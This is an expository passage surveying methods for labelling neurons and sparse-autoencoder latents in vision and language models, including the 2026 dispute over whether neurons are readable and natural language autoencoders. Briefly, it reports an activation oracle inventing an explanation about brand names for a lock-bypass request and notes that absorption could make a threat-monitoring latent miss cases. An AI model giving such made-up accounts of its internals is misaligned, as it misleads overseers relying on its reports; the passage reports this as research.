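These formulas describe only the top 0.5% of a unit's activations. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, divided each unit's activations into five ranges and found a three-concept formula for each range. One neuron responded to streets in all five ranges, but in more specific settings as its activation rose. Another responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges.

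About 85% of 128 units were polysemantic by this method, compared with the 31% that Mu and Andreas had found for the strongest activations. The figure is higher partly because, under a stricter rule, a unit counted as having one meaning only if its labels for all five ranges were related. La Rosa and colleagues warn that these judgements are subjective.

The labels for weak activations were uninformative. In the lowest range, 93% of units received labels such as "Black OR Blue OR Grey", and untrained networks produced labels of this kind in every range. Yet the average IoU was 0.27 in the lowest range and only 0.09 in the highest. Weak activations and common colours both cover much of an image, so they overlap heavily even if the unit detects no particular concept. Comparing the average scores of two labelling methods can therefore be misleading if the methods cover different activation ranges.

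### Adding concepts up

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, consider five formulas of three concepts each, or 15 concepts per neuron, too hard to follow. They also object that logical formulas treat a neuron as either on or off. But they agree that weak activations matter. They switched off each neuron in the classifier ResNet-50 and measured how much the predictions for each image changed. The 0.2% of images that activated a neuron most accounted for only 1.5% of its total effect, and the top 10% for 31%.

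Their alternative is a weighted sum of concepts. The predicted activation on image x is

s(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ P(cᵢ | x)

where P(cᵢ | x) is the probability that the image shows concept cᵢ, and wᵢ is that concept's weight. One ResNet-50 neuron responds strongly to snow and skiing and more weakly to dogs. With invented weights, its label could be "2 × snow + 1.2 × skiing + 0.6 × dog". For a picture of a husky in the snow, with probabilities of 0.9 for snow, 0.1 for skiing and 0.9 for a dog, the prediction is 1.8 + 0.12 + 0.54 = 2.46. For a dog on a sofa, it is 0.54. The formula "snow OR skiing OR dog" would accept both pictures without distinguishing between them.

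To find the weights, the program fits the neuron's activations on all the images, not just the top ones, with a penalty that keeps most weights at zero. It then adds concepts to the final label one at a time, stopping at ten or earlier if the next concept would raise the correlation with the real activations by less than 0.02. SigLIP, the image-text model, supplies the probabilities.

The table compares these labels with single concepts from CLIP-Dissect. The scores are average correlations between predicted and real activations on images that the program had not used for fitting.

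| Network | CLIP-Dissect | Linear Explanations | Concepts per linear label |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 4.7 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 4.3 |
| VGG-16 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 6.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.17 | 0.35 | 1.8 |
| ViT-L/32 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 1.5 |

For the last two networks, both vision transformers, the scores at least doubled with fewer than two concepts per label. So longer labels explain only part of the gain, and fitting the whole range of activations probably helps too.

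A different SigLIP model made the predictions for the test, which may have favoured labels based on SigLIP. When a CLIP model made the predictions instead, the linear method's lead for ResNet-50 shrank to 0.30 against 0.17. Much of the neurons' behaviour remains unexplained. On a version of OpenAI's ablation score, which replaces a neuron's real activations with the predicted ones, the linear labels for ResNet-50 averaged 0.07 out of 1, and CLIP-Dissect's 0.02.

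A sum also cannot express a condition. If a neuron fires on dogs only when they are on a leash, any positive weight for "dog" predicts some activation for every dog. The logical formula "dog AND leash" would be shorter and more accurate.

How long a label should be depends on its use. Someone searching a catalogue for neurons that respond to dogs would miss one that responds to both snow and dogs if its label mentioned only snow. A program can handle six weighted concepts as easily as one, but a person reading hundreds of labels will probably remember only the first concept in each.

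### Several labels for one unit

Another option is to keep each label short and give each unit more than one. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) does this for units in language models. The method samples 1,000 text excerpts from the top 1% of each unit's activations. An embedding model turns the excerpts into vectors, and a clustering algorithm sorts them into five groups of similar texts. Gemini 1.5 Pro then writes a label for each group from its 20 most activating excerpts.

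OpenAI had listed one GPT-2 XL neuron as possibly having a single meaning, but PRISM's five labels for it included quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles. If a unit responds to only one thing, its five labels should be nearly the same. This was the case for another unit, whose labels nearly all mentioned units of time. Kopf and colleagues therefore measure how polysemantic a unit is by the average similarity of its five labels.

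To test a label, a language model writes texts that fit it. The score is the chance that one of these texts activates the unit more than an ordinary text does. The table gives the average score of each unit's best label, the average score of all five labels, and the score of labels from earlier work. The earlier labels come from OpenAI for GPT-2 XL and from Gur-Arieh and colleagues for the other models.

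| Units | Best of five | Average of five | Earlier labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 Small, latents | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma, latents | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

The best of PRISM's five labels scores much higher than OpenAI's single label, partly because having five attempts helps even when the labels are wrong. When Kopf and colleagues gave each GPT-2 XL neuron five labels that belonged to other neurons, the best of them scored 0.65, about the same as OpenAI's real labels. The average of PRISM's own five labels was no higher. So some of the labels describe their neuron well, but a reader can't assume that any particular one does. Five labels for each neuron in GPT-2 XL would also produce more than 1.5 million labels in total.

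### Grouping texts by what caused the activation

PRISM groups texts by their overall similarity, so it may put together texts that activate a unit for different reasons or separate texts that activate it for the same reason. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) groups texts by the parts of the model that caused the activation.

Their method, CircuitLens, works on transcoders. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it learns to imitate what an MLP layer does instead of rebuilding a set of activations. This makes it easy to calculate how much a latent j in an earlier layer contributes to a later latent i at token t:

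contribution = fⱼ(t) · (dⱼ · eᵢ)

Here fⱼ(t) is the earlier latent's activation, dⱼ its output direction and eᵢ the later latent's input direction. A similar formula gives the contribution of each attention head. For each of 100 texts that activate a latent, the program lists the strongest contributors. It then measures how similar two lists A and B are by dividing the number of contributors they share by the number that appear in either:

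J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If one text's contributors are {p, q, r} and another's are {q, r, s}, the similarity is 2/4, or 0.5. A clustering algorithm groups texts with similar lists, and unlike PRISM's, it doesn't need the number of groups to be set in advance. A language model describes each group and then merges the descriptions into one label.

In Gemma 2 2B, latents averaged 1.05 groups of activating texts in the first layer, 4.5 in layer 7 and 2.95 in layer 21. More groups do not always mean more concepts. One latent in layer 12 had several groups on different subjects, with no obvious pattern across them. The tokens that contributed through attention showed that every activating word referred to something the text had already mentioned or had marked with a word like "the", "this" or "former". Someone reading only the activating words would have called this latent polysemantic, though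 a single rule of grammar seems to cover all the groups.

Analysing the inputs of 1,000 latents took about eight hours on one graphics processor, so a layer with 16,000 latents would take about 130 hours. Golimblevskaia and colleagues found that the method produced far fewer labels with extremely low clarity than methods based only on activations. They tested only transcoder latents, so it is unclear how well the method would work on neurons, whose contributors are less sparse.

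### Whether latents are easier to label than neurons

SAEs are supposed to make such labels unnecessary by giving each concept its own latent. Early evidence strongly favoured them. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, one of the researchers rated how interpretable units were without knowing which were neurons and which were latents. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14, and the median latent scored 12. Bricken and colleagues also compared two language models that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched each latent from one model with the latent from the other whose activations were most similar. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons, so latents are less likely than neurons to be accidents of one training run.

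Paulo and colleagues compared automatic labels for latents and neurons in two larger models. Neuron activations are rarely exactly zero, so the researchers counted a neuron as active on a token only if it was among the 32 or 256 most active. The table gives median accuracy on fuzzing, then on detection.

| Units | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Latents, largest residual stream SAE | 0.76 / 0.74 | 0.81 / 0.83 |
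| Neurons, 32 most active | 0.62 / 0.59 | 0.55 / 0.53 |
| Neurons, 256 most active | 0.59 / 0.57 | 0.54 / 0.53 |

Labels assigned to latents at random scored 0.51 on both tests, and labels for the latents of a randomly initialised SAE scored 0.55 and 0.54. By this measure, the labels for Llama's neurons were little better than random ones.

In other tests, labels for neurons did better than labels for latents. On the input test by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, labels based on top-activating examples passed far more often for neurons in the instruction-tuned version of the same Llama model than for latents in the original. PRISM's labels also scored higher for neurons than for latents, and Kopf and colleagues conclude that neurons can be labelled more reliably.

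Much of this conflict probably comes from differences between the tests. The tests on which neurons do better compare a unit's activations on texts written from its label with its activations on other texts. A neuron has some activation on nearly any text, so a vaguely correct label can produce a small difference in the right direction. A latent that responds to something very specific may stay at zero on both sets, so its label gets no credit. PRISM's formula, as published, counts a tie as a failure, which could explain why the average for Gemma's latents fell to 0.43, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Detection and fuzzing instead use real texts that activate the unit, which suits latents because they are clearly on or off.

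PRISM also compares neurons and latents from different models. Its neurons come from GPT-2 XL and Llama, and its latents from GPT-2 Small and Gemma. Puri and colleagues avoided this problem by testing both in one layer of one model, and found that the latents' labels were purer but less clear than the neurons'. The results also depend on how good the neuron labels are, and in 2026 some researchers returned to neurons, using better labelling methods.

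### Feature splitting

Researchers choose how many latents an SAE has, and this choice affects which concepts get a latent. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs of several sizes on the same layer. The smallest, with 512 latents, had one latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as a string of letters and digits. The SAE with 4,096 latents had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting.

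Two of the three latents were easy to tell apart because one preferred letters and the other digits. The third seemed to follow no rule until the researchers decoded some of the strings that activated it and found that it responded to base64 encoding readable text. An explainer given only the undecoded strings would probably label all three latents "base64". Each latent does fire only on base64, but a reader would be wrong to infer from the label that it fires on all base64.

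Splitting also affects which words latents promote. In the smallest SAE, a latent for the word "the" in mathematical writing promotes words such as "denominator" and "remainder". A larger SAE has a latent for "the" in texts about machine learning, which promotes "dataset" and "classifier". Bricken and colleagues suggest that a small SAE summarises the model's features and a larger one shows them in more detail. But latents can merge as well as split when the SAE grows, so the finer latents are not simply subdivisions of the coarser ones. A concept therefore has no fixed number of units, even in one layer of one model.

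### Feature absorption

When a concept splits cleanly, the narrower latents together cover everything the broad one did. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a messier case, in which the broad latent remains but stops firing on some of its examples because a narrower latent fires on them instead. For example, a latent that appears to mean "starts with S" may fire on most words beginning with S but not on "short", which has its own latent.

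SAE training encourages this. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" as a direction s and "short" as a direction t, both of length one and at right angles. On most S words the activation vector is s, and on "short" it is s + t. An SAE with one latent for each direction rebuilds s + t by activating both at strength 1, so its activations add up to 2. If the "short" latent instead had the direction (s + t)/√2, it could rebuild s + t alone at strength √2, or about 1.41, while the "starts with S" latent stayed off. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the second has a smaller penalty on activations. A penalty on the number of active latents also favours the second, which uses one latent instead of two.

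The label "starts with S" can have exceptions that nobody could guess from its meaning. The latent's top-activating examples won't reveal these exceptions, because all of those examples start with S. Only a test of precision, which starts from words that fit the label, would find them. In monitoring, a latent labelled as responding to threats could likewise miss one common kind of threat.

Chanin and colleagues studied first letters because the correct answer is known for every word. They trained probes to detect the letters, then looked for words where the probe was right but the letter's main latents did not activate and another latent supplied the missing information. They tested hundreds of SAEs and concluded that changing the number or sparsity of the latents would not solve the problem.

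Later designs changed the training instead. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train a small group of latents to rebuild the activations by itself, a larger group that includes the first to do the same, and so on. The smallest group has no room for a "short" latent, so its "starts with S" latent has to fire on "short" too. This greatly reduced absorption but made reconstruction slightly worse. *OrtSAE* (2025) penalises latents whose directions are too similar. In the example, the absorbing latent has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with s, so the penalty would discourage it. The paper reports 65% less absorption than in a standard SAE.

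Neither design guarantees one latent per concept. Chanin and colleagues showed in *Feature Hedging* (2025) that an SAE with too few latents tends to mix features that often occur together. The inner groups of a Matryoshka SAE are small by design, so they can have this problem too.

### Concepts that have no name

All these methods assume that ordinary language contains the right label, if only as a long phrase. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) reject this assumption. They argue that models and people have different concepts, so existing words will often fit a model's concepts badly. A short label would then be too vague, and a long one too detailed to be useful elsewhere. They propose inventing new words, as people do when they need to refer to something often.

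Researchers added new words to a language model's vocabulary and trained only the vectors that represent those words. One word controlled the length of the model's answers, and another made the answers more varied. Both words stood for ideas that people already had, so the experiment shows that a model can learn a new word from people but leaves open whether the reverse is possible.

One reply is that many apparent gaps in vocabulary are only gaps in a program's list of concepts or in the evidence given to an explainer. Mu and Andreas's program had no entry for vertical rails, although English has words for them. No one had a ready-made name for base64 that encodes readable characters, but that short phrase describes it well once someone has worked out what it is. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim could answer that the phrase is easy to find only because people had already invented base64 and the idea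 of readable characters.

A follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), asked models to explain their new words in ordinary language, then put the explanations into prompts to test whether they had the same effect as the words. Some did, which suggests that ordinary language was good enough in those cases. But the models also produced some synonyms that had a similar effect on the model but seemed, to people, unrelated. A label containing such a synonym could score well with a simulator and still mislead a human reader.

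A new word would be of little use for a unit that merely mixes several things. A name for a neuron that responds to both citations and Korean text, for example, would add nothing to a list of its triggers. One way to tell an unnamed concept from a mixture is to show people some examples and test whether they can recognise new ones of a kind they have not seen. Schut and colleagues (2023) tried something similar with the chess program AlphaZero. They extracted concepts from it and taught them to four grandmasters using chess positions instead of descriptions. All four then did better on new positions that involved the same concepts.

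## Whether neurons are unreadable or were badly labelled

In late 2026, researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and in Anthropic's Fellows Program argued that most neurons in modern language models are readable, and that weak methods produced many of the bad labels. For years before that, most researchers had treated the typical neuron as a mixture that no short label could describe.

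### The famous examples reread

Cammarata started OpenAI's labelling project and now works at Goodfire. About 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by that project's most generous measure. Cammarata's October 2026 essay, which opened the dispute, gives much higher figures for Qwen3-32B, a recent open model. The essay counts "poles", meaning the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation. It reports that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and nobody yet understands the remaining 2% to 4%.

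These estimates come from preliminary audits, and Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. The rise from 1.7% to 90% can't be credited to better labelling alone, because the models and measures differ.

Much of the essay is about image models, which provided the best-known evidence for superposition. One neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019, a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car feature where it would cause little interference, so that later neurons could recover it. This explanation requires some later neuron to read the combination, and Cammarata now reports that none does. Cammarata also knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

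The last layer of the image classifier InceptionV1 had almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata retrained the network with later improvements to the architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and found that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly readable. Neurons in the small versions covered coarser categories rather than more arbitrary mixtures. For example, one neuron responded to many kinds of car where a larger network had several specialised ones. The small versions should have contained more arbitrary mixtures if networks combine unrelated things in one neuron when they have too few neurons.

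This result counts against superposition as the explanation for InceptionV1, but it doesn't show that the old labels were at fault. The original architecture still produces messy deep layers when retrained. Cammarata mainly blames the architecture and says weak tools made the problem look worse.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) suggests that how well neurons can be labelled depends on the network as well as the labeller. GPT-4o mini labelled 100 random neurons in a language model trained to keep only a few neurons active at a time. It then used each label to predict which of 20 new texts activated the neuron, as half of them did. The average accuracy was 0.866, 43% higher than for an ordinary model with the same loss, which implies a score of about 0.61 for the ordinary model.

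In language models, Cammarata attributes most of the remaining apparent mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron comes to detect related things during training. One neuron began by detecting "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the neuron's top examples after training might call it polysemantic.

Some neurons seem to have a mixture of unrelated functions because of the tool used to label them. One tool listed several unrelated functions for a neuron that responds to the *Titanic*, but the neuron was often detecting that the next word was "boat". The tool missed this because it used only the preceding text.

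People can easily find a connection between two triggers after the fact, though, and they saw patterns even along random directions in BERT. Watching a neuron grow is better evidence, because each offshoot has to appear next to something the neuron already detects. Even a real connection doesn't make a short label complete. For example, a program that searches for neurons related to home repairs would still miss the one labelled "iy".

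### Three tests of agent-written labels

In November, Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire tested similar claims on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such models divide each MLP layer into many small blocks called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them.

To test how many activations the model needs, the researchers first switched off the weakest 92.2% in the chosen experts. This left 320 of 4,096 neurons per layer on each token and raised the loss by 2.9%. For a model with a loss of 2, for example, that would be a rise of 0.058, which would lower the typical probability of the correct next token by about 6%. Tigges and colleagues also found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are in the top or bottom 3% of their range. This matters for labels because a description of strong activations would be of little use if weak ones had most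 of the effect. The pattern may not hold for every network, since weaker activations accounted for most of a neuron's effect in ResNet-50.

They then grouped each neuron's activations into "modes" by which earlier neurons caused them and how later neurons used them. CircuitLens, described above, also groups activations by cause but does not use their later effects. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of the neuron's causal effect. One neuron that responds to Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

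Finally, agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote labels, which the researchers tested in three ways.

In the **detection** test, a judge model reads the label and predicts whether the neuron will fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the non-firing passages were random text. This is the easiest of the three tests, because a random passage rarely resembles the label. For the Colorado neuron, "US states" would probably score almost as well as "Colorado", since few random passages mention any state. Even 95% accuracy can mean many false alarms in ordinary use. If the judge is wrong about 5% of both firing and non-firing passages, and a neuron fires strongly in 100 of 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag about 5,000.

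**Simulation.** A model uses the label to predict the neuron's activation on each token. The researchers switch the neuron off, which damages the model's predictions, and then put the simulated activations in its place. The score is

restored share = damage repaired by the simulated activations / most damage that could be repaired

The average score was 73%. Suppose that switching off a neuron raises the loss by 0.0010, of which at most 0.0008 is repairable. Simulated activations that repair 0.00058 would score 73%, although they leave 42% of the original damage. This test is much more demanding than detection, because the simulation has to get the strength of each activation roughly right, and because errors are measured by their effect on the model's predictions. But it covers only strong activations, and the score can't be compared directly with OpenAI's ablation score, which used a different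 baseline.

In input synthesis, a model reads a label and writes text meant to activate the neuron. Some of this text activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. A vague label would be unlikely to produce such text, so this is good evidence that the labels identify something that activates the neurons. But the test can't show that a label is complete. The Colorado neuron's label could leave out tornadoes and still pass with text full of references to Denver and the Rockies. The text may also be unlike anything a person would write.

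A label that passed all three tests could therefore still be too broad or omit a rare trigger. A harder version of the detection test would use passages that barely fit the label or barely miss it, as DAFI's boundary prompts do.

### The neuron that adds "John"

Shone and Dunlap began with the neuron's output. A neuron's output vector is fixed, so if it mixed two unrelated concepts, the neuron would add both whenever it fired. They found such mixing in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

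They read the output vectors with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a table that records how much a small change in each number at one point in a network changes each number at a later point. The J-lens averages these tables over many token positions and uses the result to read out concepts from the middle of the model (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*). Unlike vocabulary projection, it can therefore account for what later layers do. However, some positions contribute very noisy values, which can corrupt the average.

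Neuron 2,760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is much easier to understand from its output. It adds the name John in response to two prompts, one for John the Ripper and one for the fourth Gospel, that otherwise have almost nothing in common. Its automatic label, which comes from the database that Choi and colleagues built from top-activating text, never mentions John.

The neuron's sign could also mislead a labeller. In this model, the activation is

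a = σ(g) · u

where g is a gate and u a signal. When g is strongly negative, σ(g) is close to zero and the neuron adds almost nothing. In this neuron, the gate is open only when the activation is negative. If w is the output vector, the neuron in practice adds a multiple of −w. The name John should therefore appear among the tokens that w suppresses, and an explainer shown only the tokens that w promotes would miss it.

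"Adds the name John" is a better label for what this neuron does, but it is incomplete because a reader can't tell from it whether the neuron also fires on a prompt about John Lennon, or whether it would help detect text about the Gospels. Shone and Dunlap show that a neuron can have unrelated inputs and a single output concept. Anyone who wants to use such a neuron as a detector still has to account for the unrelated inputs.

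They also tested two other objections to neurons. The first is that the meaning of a vector changes between layers, which would make it hard to relate neurons in different layers. They moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the meaning stayed roughly the same across most layers. The second is that facts are spread over many neurons. This turned out to be true, as they usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong. But these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so their labels could still help someone understand how the model recalls it.

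Three months earlier, other researchers at Anthropic (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) wrote in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that each neuron activation contributes to several features of the computation, depending on the context. The two descriptions differ, but they can be partly reconciled if later layers use the same vector in different ways.

In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one vector that steers a model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer it towards one task but, when added together, steer it towards a third, unrelated one. These examples show that one readable concept in an output vector does not guarantee one effect at every strength. Because the vectors were trained to behave this way, they don't show that ordinary neurons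 often do.

In their second post, Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector". The context determines how much of the vector the neuron adds, and a researcher can also add the vector directly. They steered successfully with neurons chosen by an agent or a simple similarity search, which seems to conflict with the very low faithfulness scores that Puri and colleagues found for neurons. But Puri and colleagues may barely have amplified their neurons. They also used a random sample, while Shone and Dunlap chose neurons for the task and looked at their outputs first.

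### Circuits built from neurons

A separate argument against neurons was that even a simple behaviour involves too many of them. Arora, Wu and colleagues had challenged this in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* in January 2026, well before the Goodfire essay. They looked for circuits, small sets of units that account for a behaviour by themselves.

Their main task was subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is", and after "The parent" it should do the opposite. Let m be the difference between the logits of the right and wrong verbs. The researchers keep the circuit's activations and replace all the others with their averages, then calculate

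faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing))

where m(nothing) is the result when every unit has its average activation. If the whole model prefers "are" by 6, the circuit by 5.5 and the fully averaged model by 1, faithfulness is 4.5/5, or 0.9. A second measure, completeness, does the reverse. It averages out the circuit and keeps everything else, so a score near zero means that the rest of the model cannot do the task without it.

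In Llama 3.1 8B, circuits of about 200 neurons were nearly perfect on both measures, and were as small and as faithful as circuits of SAE latents. Earlier studies had found a large gap, and Arora and colleagues identified two causes. The earlier comparisons had used the entries of the MLP block's output vector, each of which sums contributions from all the neurons. Using the neurons' own activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The rest of the gap closed when the researchers used a new method, RelP, to estimate each neuron's influence. RelP needs a single pass through a simplified version of the model, whereas the standard method averages several noisy measurements.

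So part of the case against neurons rested on a test of something else. But a small circuit may still be hard to read, since each of its 200 neurons could have a confusing label. The sentences also came from four simple templates. On a harder task, where the model had to get from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, Arora and colleagues found small sets of neurons that stood for the intermediate steps, and steering these neurons changed the answer.

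Shilov, Fel and colleagues at Goodfire later searched for such groups without choosing the tasks in advance, in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026). For each of ten million prompts, they recorded the most influential neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, and they grouped those that repeatedly appeared together. They tested the groups on new prompts. A group passed if removing it substantially changed the model's prediction and if the prediction survived when nearly all the other neurons in the same layers were turned off.

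One group of six neurons, each in a different layer, promotes words that begin with a vowel after "an". On prompts that ended in "an", removing the group changed the predictions by a median KL divergence of 4.99. The median change was only 0.053 when the researchers kept the group, along with four neurons that are nearly always important, and removed the other 86,006 neurons in those layers.

Removing any one of the six neurons did almost no damage, which Shilov and colleagues describe as "redundant voting". A label such as "promotes words beginning with a vowel" could therefore be right about each neuron, even though switching off any one of them would suggest that it does nothing. This may be one reason Huang and colleagues found no task in GPT-2 XL on which swapping a single neuron changed the answer.

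The groups explained only part of the model's behaviour. Groups of at most 128 neurons explained the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, and of at least twelve layers on 3.3%. Shilov and colleagues say the rest may involve computations spread over many neurons, or groups their method failed to find.

### Where learned latents still do better

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, compared neurons with the latents of transcoders, which learn to imitate an MLP layer. They treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units and kept only the strongest on each token. They then tested how well a unit's activating texts could be told apart from others. Neurons did about as well as latents on texts from the top of each unit's activation range, but noticeably worse on texts from the whole range.

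This fits both sides of the dispute. Cammarata and Tigges and colleagues mostly describe strong activations, which are often readable. Earlier studies that sampled more widely found more mixtures. La Rosa and colleagues, for example, judged far more units polysemantic across five activation ranges than Mu and Andreas had using only the strongest activations. Cammarata agrees that neurons respond to more things at weaker activations, but says that these things are usually related. A neuron for Donald Trump, for instance, responds weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with Trump.

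Some specific concepts have no neuron of their own. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that respond to 1,500 particular two-word phrases. The best neurons had an average detection score of 0.988, where guessing gives 0.5. But in the text that activated each chosen unit most, the transcoder latents fired on the right phrase in 75.6% of cases and the neurons in almost none. The neurons could separate the test examples without representing the phrase, so a label based on that score would have been wrong. In a mixture-of-experts model, which has many more neurons, the figure for neurons was 20.1%.

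In another case, Gemma 3 4B used three polysemantic neurons in one layer, and no neuron specific to red, to translate the Russian word for "red". Some transcoder latents combined two to four neurons into a clean "red" unit. Shabalin and Piotrowski regard this as preliminary evidence that some neurons really are mixtures and that learned latents can separate them.

Shabalin and Piotrowski's other results favour neurons. Across 13 transcoders, many latents were near-copies of single neurons, and in late layers these copies accounted for about half of all latent activity. When they trained the same transcoder twice from different random starting points, usually most of the latents that appeared both times were such copies. In a transcoder with a million latents, only about 22,000 recurred, which is close to the layer's 20,480 neurons if each sign counts separately. A clean label for one of the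 other latents may describe something that the original model doesn't use. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far even the phrase and colour latents reflect the model itself.

### Objections to the new results

The most detailed published critique concerns the claim that models need few of their neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied Goodfire's limit of a 2.9% rise in loss to 23 open models. In each of four families of ordinary, dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, with the share falling from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3. But the number of neurons needed for each token rose, because the larger models have so many more.

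| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Even with very good labels, nobody can read 286,000 of them to understand one token. A narrower question may need far fewer labels, since the circuits for subject-verb agreement have 200 neurons.

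The critique also disputes the figure for Goodfire's own model. That model has a shared expert, a block that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched when they removed the other activations. If the shared expert's neurons are counted, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12% to stay within the same limit. The correction weakens the result but doesn't reverse it, because 12% is still a small minority.

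Another problem is that neurons in an expert receive only the tokens the router sends them. A neuron may seem to respond to one kind of word because the router has removed most of the others. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai did not repeat this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token, so the result may not apply there.

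Another objection is that the results depend on the text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the blogger testingthewaters (2026) argues that interpretability is most useful when a model does something unexpected, and asks which documents Goodfire used. The blogger suggests testing the methods on nonsense, jailbreaks, system prompts, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, and patterns the model has to learn from the prompt. The blogger also proposes checking whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than a simple baseline, reading the prompt.

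Goodfire's input synthesis test bears on this objection. The labels led to text outside the corpus that activated the neurons very strongly, so they were not merely summaries of examples the agents had seen. But if the corpus of 10 billion tokens did not contain a neuron's strongest trigger, it may also lack other triggers that the neuron's label doesn't mention.

The remaining disagreement is partly about what counts as one concept. Cammarata notes that the 90% figure depends on choices such as whether closely related idioms in two languages are one job or two, but does not think this matters much. That may be right for a theory of how networks learn, where the important question is whether the things that share a neuron are related. But someone who uses the label to find or block a particular kind of text needs to know exactly which of those things the label covers. inneratom-ai plans a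 labelling study to test the 90% figure, and its result will depend on what the raters count as one concept.

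## Describing a whole activation in words

Some newer methods translate the whole activation vector at one position in a text into sentences, without labelling individual units, so nobody has to read thousands of labels to understand one token. Precision and recall don't apply to these descriptions because each concerns a single input, whereas a label has to hold for every input that activates its unit. Researchers have therefore had to look for other checks.

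### Asking questions about an activation

Early systems of this kind were language models trained to answer questions about an activation they were given, such as "What language is this text in?" The right answers come from the text that produced the activation. In the dataset for one such method, LatentQA, an opening prompt might tell an assistant to talk about quantum mechanics, so the researchers know that answers about the later conversation should reflect that instruction. Models trained to answer many kinds of question are now called activation oracles.

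Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, point out two weaknesses of oracles. They can be trained only on questions whose answers are already known, and the question itself gives the oracle a hint. An oracle asked whether the model represents its user as a Russian speaker can say yes because that sounds plausible. In tests on oracles the researchers trained themselves, rewording a question moved the scores by about ten percentage points either way. One oracle, asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, made up an explanation about memorable brand names.

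### A round trip through English

Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic published in May 2026, need neither questions nor known answers. Like SAEs, they are trained to rebuild an activation, but the information has to pass through a text of at most about 500 tokens instead of a list of latents. One adapted copy of the subject model, the *verbaliser*, turns an activation into text, and a second, the *reconstructor*, turns the text back into an activation.

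Let h be the residual stream vector at one token, usually from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, rescaled to length one. The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt that asks it to describe a vector, with a scaled-up copy of h in place of a word's embedding. It writes four or five short passages, together called the explanation z. The reconstructor is a copy of the subject model that stops at the layer h came from. It takes z as input, and a learned linear map converts the reconstructor's activation at the last token into a reconstruction, ĥ. The training objective is to minimise the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖².

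The two copies learn differently. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, because the researchers have the vector it should produce. They have no correct text for the verbaliser, so it learns by reinforcement learning. In the versions for open models, the verbaliser writes several explanations of the same activation, and training makes it more likely to write explanations like those that led to a smaller reconstruction error.

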